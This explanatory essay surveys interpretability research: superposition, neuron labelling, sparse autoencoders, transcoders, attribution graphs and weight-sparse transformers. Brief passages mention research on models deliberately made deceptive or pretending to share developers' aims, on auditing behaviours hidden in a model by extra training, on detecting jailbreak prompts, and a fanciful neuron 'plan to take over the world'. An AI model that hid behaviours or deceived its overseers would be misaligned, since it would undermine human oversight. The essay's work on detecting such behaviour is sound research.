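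We can estimate how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in d dimensions by choosing every coordinate of each direction with a coin flip, +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The cosine of the angle between two such directions is an average of d random signs, so its size is typically about 1/√d. Call a pair too close if the size of its cosine exceeds ε, which happens with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among n directions there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number that are too close is less than n²e^(−dε²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of coin flips produces no pair that is too close, so n can be as large as e^(dε²/4). With ε = 0.2, which keeps every angle between 78° and 102°, a space of 1,000 dimensions can hold at least 22,000 directions, and one of 2,000 dimensions at least 485 million.

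### Five features in two neurons

Two neurons can hold five features if the directions are evenly spaced, 72° apart. Suppose the features are chess, rain, tax, violins and moss, and the neurons can take negative values, as they can in many current models:

| Feature | Direction | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Rain | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Tax | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
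| Violins | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Moss | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read out a feature, a later unit multiplies each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row of the table and adds the results. When the text is only about chess, this gives 1 for chess, 0.31 for rain and moss, and −0.81 for tax and violins. Adding a bias of −0.31 and setting negative values to zero then leaves only chess above zero.

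The scheme fails when the text is about chess and tax at once. The activations add up to 0.19 and 0.59, which give 0.19 for chess, 0.19 for tax and 0.62 for rain. After the bias and the cutoff, only rain is left, though the text doesn't mention it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example in which "dog" and "heart" together come out as "apple". If each feature is present in 1% of texts, independently of the others, some pair of features that aren't neighbours occurs together about once in 2,000 texts, so a network loses little by sharing neurons between features. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks learned a pentagon like this one when the features were rare enough.

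Nobody could label neuron A from what activates it, because it responds strongly to chess, weakly to rain and moss, and negatively to tax and violins. The choice of neighbours is also arbitrary, since any other order around the circle would have worked equally well. If real networks are like this, researchers have to separate the features before studying anything else. They usually try to do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

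A neuron can have several meanings without superposition, however. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two neurons represent just two features, in perpendicular directions halfway between the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. The idea that a network may spread one concept over many units is much older than the recent work, and Barez and colleagues trace it to Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

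### GPT-4 labels GPT-2

Interpreting neurons by hand is slow, so in 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of its much older GPT-2, according to Simon Willison's note on *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The largest version, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 passages of text with a neuron's activation on each token, and GPT-4 wrote a short label for the neuron. They then gave GPT-4 only the label and other passages, and it predicted the activation on each token. They scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

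This test is demanding. Suppose a neuron's real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, and GPT-4 uses the label to predict 0, 0, 8, 0 and 8. The label scores only 0.61, even though GPT-4 correctly picked the one token that activates the neuron and was wrong about just one other.

Most labels scored badly, and so did labels that people wrote. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger labelled models. In GPT-2 XL, 5,203 neurons (1.7%) had labels that scored above 0.7, which means the label accounted for about half the variation in the neuron's activity. The test passages included some chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. With random passages alone, the share was about 0.2%.

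### A neuron for pointed things

Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew much of his earlier argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He calls his new view a working hypothesis. He looked again at the pictures that activate the cat-and-car neuron, searching for a single feature they might share, and decided it was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

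The neuron's response to other pictures supports this. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. The Hindustan Times reports that it responds to pool tables, which the label "cat and car" would not predict, and stays inactive for a dobermann's face and a snail's shell. The old observation still holds under the new label. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

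Cammarata's experiments with whole networks are better evidence than one reinterpreted neuron. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, without changing its size or training data, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and found that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader categories. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. Superposition implies that a network short of neurons should instead combine unrelated things in the same neuron. These are image networks, which don't have to store the many facts about the world that a language model stores.

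Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures in language models to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron extends from one meaning to closely related ones as training goes on. One neuron responded at first to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", where the two letters are not adjacent. In extracts that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes another neuron that responded to "pr", some Bengali text and some encoded web addresses. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr".

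These histories make the neurons less mysterious, but a reader who knew only the first meaning of the "iy" neuron would not have predicted the third. An accurate label has to list each meaning or describe a connection between them that someone may see only afterwards. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and whose team had worked out the modular addition network, said some of Cammarata's examples still looked polysemantic to him. According to IBTimes UK, he thought the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose.

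A determined labeller might find a theme in any collection of passages. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, tested for this by having AI agents label 120 neurons from each of several models, using the passages that activated each neuron most. The test also included 96 fake neurons, each made up of passages from different neurons. The agents found no function in any of the fakes. So this labelling procedure rarely invents a meaning, although the result depends on the agents' instructions and might not hold for a person who badly wants to find a pattern.

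### What the percentages count

Newspapers have set several of Cammarata's figures side by side, but they measure different things:

| Model and year | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | 1.7% of all 307,200 neurons | A label predicts the activations well |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | About 70% of a random 500 neurons | One main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles | One main job, often with small related offshoots |

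The first two rows concern the same network, which didn't change between 2023 and 2026. AI tools for studying it improved, but the test also became easier to pass, because the researchers replaced a test of prediction with a judgement about meaning. The label with one false alarm in five tokens scores 0.61, which would fail the 2023 test, but the neuron might well have one main meaning. Mowshowitz also warns against treating the change from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement. A fair comparison would apply the old test to the new labels.

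The third row also changes what is being counted. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that goes positive for chess and negative for rain has two poles with one job each. If 90% of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles are clean in only 81% of neurons. (GPT-2's neurons hardly go below zero, so for them the distinction makes little difference.)

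Random error is minor, about four percentage points either way for a sample of 500. The choice of threshold matters more, as Cammarata points out. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how broadly the job is defined. He classifies another 7% of the poles in Qwen3-32B as having two related jobs, and 2–4% as not yet understood.

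Cammarata reports "similar results" for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and refers readers to a technical paper. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out on 10 November, but it studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about one-eightieth as many parameters. The claim about K3 therefore has much less support than the claim about smaller models.

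### Testing the labels again

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, again tested neuron labels by using them to predict firing. An AI agent experiments on a neuron and describes it in words. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the neuron will fire in a passage, and is right 95% of the time when passages that activate the neuron are compared with random text. It can also write passages that activate neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token collection.

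The 95% figure is less impressive for a neuron that seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is right about 95% of those passages and 95% of the rest. In 100,000 passages, the model correctly picks out 95 and wrongly picks out nearly 5,000. A passage about Colorado is also easier to tell from random text than from a passage about Wyoming.

A harder test is whether the description can replace the neuron. The researchers switched a neuron off, which made the network's predictions worse, and then put back activations that a model had simulated from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired. The test is good evidence because it measures an effect on the network rather than agreement with a reader's impression. But the researchers replaced only one neuron at a time, and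 errors that are harmless in one neuron may add up across thousands.

One reason to focus on strong activations is that when Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the network's expert layers on each token, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They found that most neurons have one role, or one that matters far more than the rest, but they accept that some are truly polysemantic.

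That result comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Describing each of those 286,000 neurons in ten words would take almost three million words for a single token. The number of neurons needed rose with model size in all four families the group compared, though only 1.4-fold in one.

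This counts neurons and doesn't examine their meanings, so despite the title, it doesn't show that the neurons are unreadable. The group plans a separate test of the 90% figure. The count is still relevant to Bonini's paradox, because a larger model may have clearer parts and still take longer to read. Some of the clarity may also come from the model's design. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the group found that neurons looked selective largely because each expert receives only certain kinds of token. It had not yet checked this in the model Goodfire studied.

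### Neurons in combination

Nanda's main objection is that understanding part of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete understanding. The Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. The example is fanciful, but the same problem occurs in the nine-parameter network. Its two hidden neurons have accurate labels, "at least one input is on" and "both are on". The network detects that exactly one input is on if the second neuron's output weight is −2, but that at least one is on if the weight is −1. The neurons and their labels are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from the labels which of the two the network detects.

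In principle, anyone can read the weights too. But GPT-2 XL's neurons form about 47 billion pairs, and many effects involve more than two neurons, so researchers have to find out which combinations matter.

A label based on what activates a neuron may leave out the neuron's effect. When a neuron in a language model is active, it adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the signal that passes through the layers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working at Anthropic, found a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both when the text is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated label for what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". Reading the neuron's output as well shows what the two contexts have in common.

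Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This counts against the worst version of superposition, but a neuron may still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

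Several groups of neurons may be able to perform the same function. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes experiments that changed the activations of chosen neurons in small language models to see which changes would flip an answer. For a question about *The Lion King*, the smallest set that worked had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in a third. The effect grew gradually as more neurons changed. Two sets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer for 13 of 15 questions where the model preferred its original answer only weakly, and for 4 of 13 where the preference was stronger. The researchers chose the cutoff between weaker and stronger preferences after seeing some of the results. A correct label for one of these neurons wouldn't show whether the answer depended on it.

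Some combinations of neurons are small and have a clear role. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports a search across ten million prompts for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that act together. Six of them largely control when the model writes "an". The researchers measured the effect with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical. Switching off the six neurons changed the model's predictions by a median of 4.99. Switching off every other neuron in the same six layers, except four that are always active, changed the predictions by only 0.053. The attention heads and the other layers still ran, so the six neurons explain only one step in how the model produces the word.

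Even if people can read single neurons, neurons may not be the best parts to label. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an image network from 2012, principal components gave more complete and more easily interpreted explanations than single neurons did. Principal components are combinations of neurons that mark the directions in which activations vary most. Cammarata could reply that old architectures produced messy neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in recent language models describe the model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, so researchers can work with neurons and still get small circuits.

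The people who most want neuron labels are often looking for behaviour that ordinary text doesn't bring out. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), by testingthewaters, makes this objection to both Goodfire publications and notes that early interpretability researchers hoped to anticipate problems in models before anyone had seen them. A label that predicts a neuron's activity well on a large collection of text may predict it badly on the unusual prompts that matter.

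In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap picked neurons to detect harmful text, using the neurons' labels, example passages and outputs, without training on labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the job. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model by further training. In that test, the auditor could compare every neuron with the same neuron in the original model, which isn't possible when an unwanted behaviour has been there since the first training run.

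## Approximating a large network with a more readable one

For about three years before Cammarata's essay, most researchers who wanted readable parts trained a second network to imitate pieces of the original network, then studied the imitation. They hoped the second network's units would be easier to label than neurons.

### From activations to features and back

The simplest imitation is the sparse autoencoder, which turns one layer's activations into a long list of feature values, mostly zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the list. In a common version of the equations in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026),

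z = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Here h is the list of activations, z is the list of feature values and ĥ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights W and biases b, and leaves the original network alone. One standard loss is

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its value, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each feature's direction vector has length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the values small and the vectors long.

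The two neurons from the previous section hold five features, including chess in the direction (1.00, 0.00), rain in (0.31, 0.95) and moss in (0.31, −0.95). A text about chess gives the activations (1, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly with chess at 1, or with rain and moss at 1.62 each, because their second coordinates cancel. If λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.10 for the first way and 0.32 for the second, so training favours the first. Setting chess to 0.95 makes the sum of the error and the penalty slightly lower, so the penalty makes features look a little weaker than they are. Many newer autoencoders, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest feature values.

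A later unit that took input from these two neurons misidentified a text about both chess and tax as one about rain. An autoencoder can make the same mistake, because rain at 0.62 reconstructs the activations exactly and incurs a smaller training penalty than chess and tax together. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tested for this kind of failure using artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data.

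### Millions of features

The dictionaries grew quickly. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues extracted about 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one of 16 million on GPT-4. About 65% of Anthropic's features were dead, meaning that they never activated in its tests. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that only 7% of OpenAI's features were dead, and that up to 90% can be dead without countermeasures.

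Both dictionaries failed to capture much of the original network's activity. Anthropic's left up to 35% of the variance unexplained. When OpenAI ran GPT-4 on activations reconstructed from its dictionary, the model's performance fell to that of one trained with roughly a tenth of the compute.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that some recent figures that look far better can mislead. Language models often have a few enormous activations, which put most of the variance along a single direction. In the model Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside that direction makes up only about 0.11% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's autoencoder rebuilt the main direction almost perfectly but missed a third of the rest. That third is only about 0.04% of the total variance, so the usual score was 99.96% explained. Across the models measured, their standard autoencoders,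 with 64 features active at a time, left 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. These autoencoders had small dictionaries and were trained on 5 million tokens, and larger ones might do better. Removing the main direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced Qwen's unexplained share by about a third, but the other models' by less than 5%.

The same direction also makes some features arbitrary. A TopK autoencoder incurs no extra penalty for using rain and moss instead of chess, so one training run may find the first solution and another the second. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much damage removing each one did. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Restoring a penalty on feature values raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. However,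 even with the main direction removed, roughly a third to a half of all the features in a dictionary still do not recur across runs.

### From Dallas to Austin

An autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP layer and predicts its output, so it can take the layer's place. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can write to the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The team, at Anthropic, trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. In Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million are active on a typical token.

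They estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Google's Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 processor, or $420 at $2 an hour. One with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma would take about 3,800 hours, or $7,700.

The replacement model uses the transcoder in place of every MLP layer and keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer network, the replacement and the original had the same most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer network and 21.7% for Haiku.

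To study a single prompt, the researchers add the exact difference between the two models back into the more readable one at every layer, as "error nodes", and freeze the attention pattern at its original values. The two models' outputs then match exactly on that prompt, and the input to each feature is now a plain sum of contributions from tokens, error nodes and earlier features. For example, an earlier feature with an activation of 2 and a connection of strength 0.3 contributes 0.6. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the words of the prompt to the answer.

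Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". After software had removed the least influential nodes, they sorted the rest by hand into groups with related meanings. The graph then had these main paths:

1. The word "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
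2. The word "capital" activates features for capitals, which activate features that make the model name one.
3. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features together activate features that make it write "Austin".
4. A weaker shortcut runs directly from the Dallas features to "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement, so the team checked the graph against Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals. The team then suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku works out the state as a step toward the answer, because a memorized link between "Dallas" and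 "Austin" would not produce "Sacramento".

However, the interventions were stronger than anything that happens in normal use. Setting features to zero was often not enough, so the researchers usually had to push them to negative multiples of their original values. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A trained person could usually see the overall picture in one or two hours, before any follow-up experiments.

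Some of the method's failures occur because it freezes attention, so it can't explain why the model attends to one word and not another. For example, Haiku answers B when asked whether the Second World War ended in (A) 1776, (B) 1945 or (C) 1865. The graph shows that Haiku copies the letter of the correct option, but not how it recognized 1945 as correct.

Error nodes can also dominate the graph. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled capitals, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace the refusal back to those words. This makes the method harder to use for studying attacks, which often rely on unusual text.

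A larger dictionary doesn't always make the graph easier to read. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the dictionary had split the idea into narrower features. The splitting got worse as the dictionary grew. The team also sometimes mislabelled features when they had only example texts to go by. They discovered this in two-digit addition, where they could check each feature on all 10,000 problems. For example, they had taken a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5.

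This trade-off between error and complexity is expected from the theory. An explanation with no error has to be as complex as the network, and the graph for one prompt is exact only because error nodes correct it, much as the list of exceptions corrected the parity rule. A bigger dictionary needs fewer corrections but takes longer to describe. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the estimate for Gemma 2 2B (3.8 × 10²⁰ operations on a billion tokens) implies a transcoder with about 63 billion parameters, some 24 times as many as the network it imitates. As a complete description of the network, the transcoder would be far worse than the network's own weights, and it is readable only because each prompt uses a tiny part of it.

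### The same output by another route

A replacement model may give the right output for the wrong reason. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs, as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). In 5% of the training examples, the input was the same list of three 1s followed by zeros. The transcoder learned a special feature for that list, although the network treats it like any other. Training penalizes the transcoder for active features, so using one instead of three lowered the penalty while keeping the output right.

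The difference appears when the list changes slightly. Raising the first number changes only the first output in the network, whereas the transcoder's special feature changes all three. Penalizing this mismatch during training removed the special feature in Olah's example. He regards the result as preliminary and doubts that a transcoder should match a real network perfectly in this respect if the network stores features in superposition.

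*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, another 2026 conference paper, demonstrates a further problem with cross-layer transcoders, using a network built by hand. The network computes whether exactly one of a and b is on and exactly one of c and d is on. Its first layer works on the two pairs separately, and its second layer combines the results. The transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features, replacing the calculation with a lookup table from the inputs to the answer. Training encourages this because it penalizes a feature that writes equally to two layers only about 1.4 times as much as one that writes to a single layer, while it penalizes two separate features twice as much.

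Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders give a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merges these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But Copenhagen and Denmark features may also reinforce each other from layer to layer in the real network, and the shorter graph would not show this.

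These errors remove steps from the calculation, so they don't cast much doubt on the Texas step, which the California swap confirmed in Haiku. But a graph that goes straight from a question to its answer is weak evidence that the model took no steps in between.

Errors also build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in the 18-layer model and in its replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar in direction, with a cosine of about 0.8. Agreement got steadily worse in later layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged even more than their directions. Larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, so a lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a more faithful replacement. The graphs still help somewhat in predicting the effects of interventions. Across 20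 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature.

How good a replacement looks depends on the test. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters agrees with the original on 98.7% of tokens, but only on a narrow set of prompts. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1 [schnell]. The resulting images keep the composition, objects and style of the originals, but differ in textures, small objects and sharp edges. These differences may not matter for studying how the generator arranges a scene, but they do for studying how it draws details such as fur.

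Part of what transcoders learn may be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found many features that each closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these account for about half of all feature activity. The other features vary more between training runs and are a poor match for the layer's response to small changes. In Gemma 3 4B, they kept only the most active neurons in a layer and trained a simple linear correction for the layer's output. This imitated the model's predictions better than a transcoder did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Without the correction, the neurons did worse on both measures, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

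This supports Cammarata's view that researchers gave up on neurons too soon, at least for late layers. Transcoders still do better on narrow concepts. When Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to its phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the results of a practical test of sparse autoencoders. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a big step forward, they should already help with some task people care about for other reasons. They chose detecting harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

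The competitor was a linear probe, a single weighted sum of a layer's activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak that were not in its training data. No single autoencoder feature was adequate, even on the training data. A combination of about 20 features was adequate there, but it did distinctly worse on the new jailbreaks. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe on the reconstructed activations also did worse than one on the originals, so some of the useful information was in the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

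The autoencoder did help the team find a flaw in its data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in irrelevant formatting such as closing brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well.

After these results, DeepMind's team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and turned to comparing models before and after further training, studying models deliberately made deceptive, and interpreting models that reason at length. Smith and colleagues doubt that networks contain a single set of "true concepts", and argue that imperfect understanding may be enough to catch a model that is only pretending to share its developers' aims. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list this pragmatic approach as one of six orientations in the field, alongside an ambitious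 one that still aims at complete understanding. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow.

The main argument for the ambitious approach is that a probe can only find what somebody has thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues expected Haiku to write rhyming verse by improvising until the last word of a line. But after a line ending in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. A probe could have confirmed that Haiku considers rhymes in advance, but only after someone had suspected it.

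DeepMind's results are a strong reason not to use autoencoders as detectors when labelled examples are available, but they are much weaker evidence about exploration, where there are no labels. Anthropic's evidence on exploration is also limited, because it consists mostly of successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and expect something quite different to replace it. They also caution that finding nothing wrong with a model is only modest evidence that the model is safe, since the method could easily have missed the problem.

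### Language models that read the graphs

One obstacle to complete understanding, the hours of human work it requires, became much smaller in 2026. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to sort features. It describes each feature from example texts and the words the feature promotes, then groups the descriptions. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40–80 features and 60 cents for one with nearly 600.

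They tried it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs from Gemma 2 2B. In 97 of them, GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country. The right answer became less likely when they suppressed that group and more likely when they amplified it. They then had it annotate graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. Another model picked the ten most interesting graphs, and people judged two of those worth presenting. In one, Gemma continues "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features for rivers are active, although the text hasn't mentioned water, and Gemma goes on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew about.

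A good description of a feature may still be a poor guide to what the feature does. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that are active when a model answers a question about the colour of grass. Both respond to green things and promote words for green. Suppressing one changes the answer to "red", but suppressing the other has no effect, because it is mainly used for colour codes such as 00FF00. The researchers assembled ten groups of similar-looking features, with only one in each group that affected the answer, and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given example texts and promoted words, the same kinds of information that GPT-5 mini received. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The researchers chose difficult cases deliberately, but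 researchers need the most help with cases like these.

Other projects automate more of the work. *ADAG* (2026) traces a graph, groups its parts, describes them and has a language model check the descriptions. *MechRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to remove connections while preserving a behaviour. The agent can then find circuits for behaviours it was not trained on. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), software can increasingly locate a circuit, but people still do most of the explaining.

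It is hard to tell how good the agents are at explaining. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments and revises its hypotheses as results come in. On six circuits that people had already analysed, its explanations seemed about as good as the published ones. But the agent's language model may have been trained on those papers, and we can't tell from an explanation whether the agent remembered it or discovered it. A network whose designer has kept its workings private would make a fairer test.

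## Networks trained to be easier to read

In the studies described so far, researchers tried to read networks that hadn't been trained to be readable. Developers can instead make readability part of training, which Barez and colleagues call interpretability by design. This means restricting the network, for example by limiting its connections, which usually makes it perform worse. Whether the approach could work for large models depends on how this loss of performance changes with model size. Developers might accept a loss that stays the same or shrinks as models grow. If the loss increases with size, readable networks will be practical only for small models, where people need them least.

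### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and reduced the number they kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

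To measure readability, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The program fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activation. The sparse model's circuits averaged about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well. When the team removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

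The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so the end of the string draws mostly on the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string. A positive signal makes a double mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

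The neurons and attention channels in this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could check what the other 32 do.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages over all the earlier tokens, so its output is roughly the share of them that are opening brackets. Another head detects a list inside a list when this share is above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets among ten tokens give 0.2, and the model correctly writes two closing brackets. The same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, and it writes only one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the complete network made it on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is much better evidence for the explanation than a small circuit alone, because nobody had used the failure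 to find the explanation.

The team explained only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubts that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

### The price of sparse weights

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. By this measure, making a network readable harmed its predictions less when the network was larger. But Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text also improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

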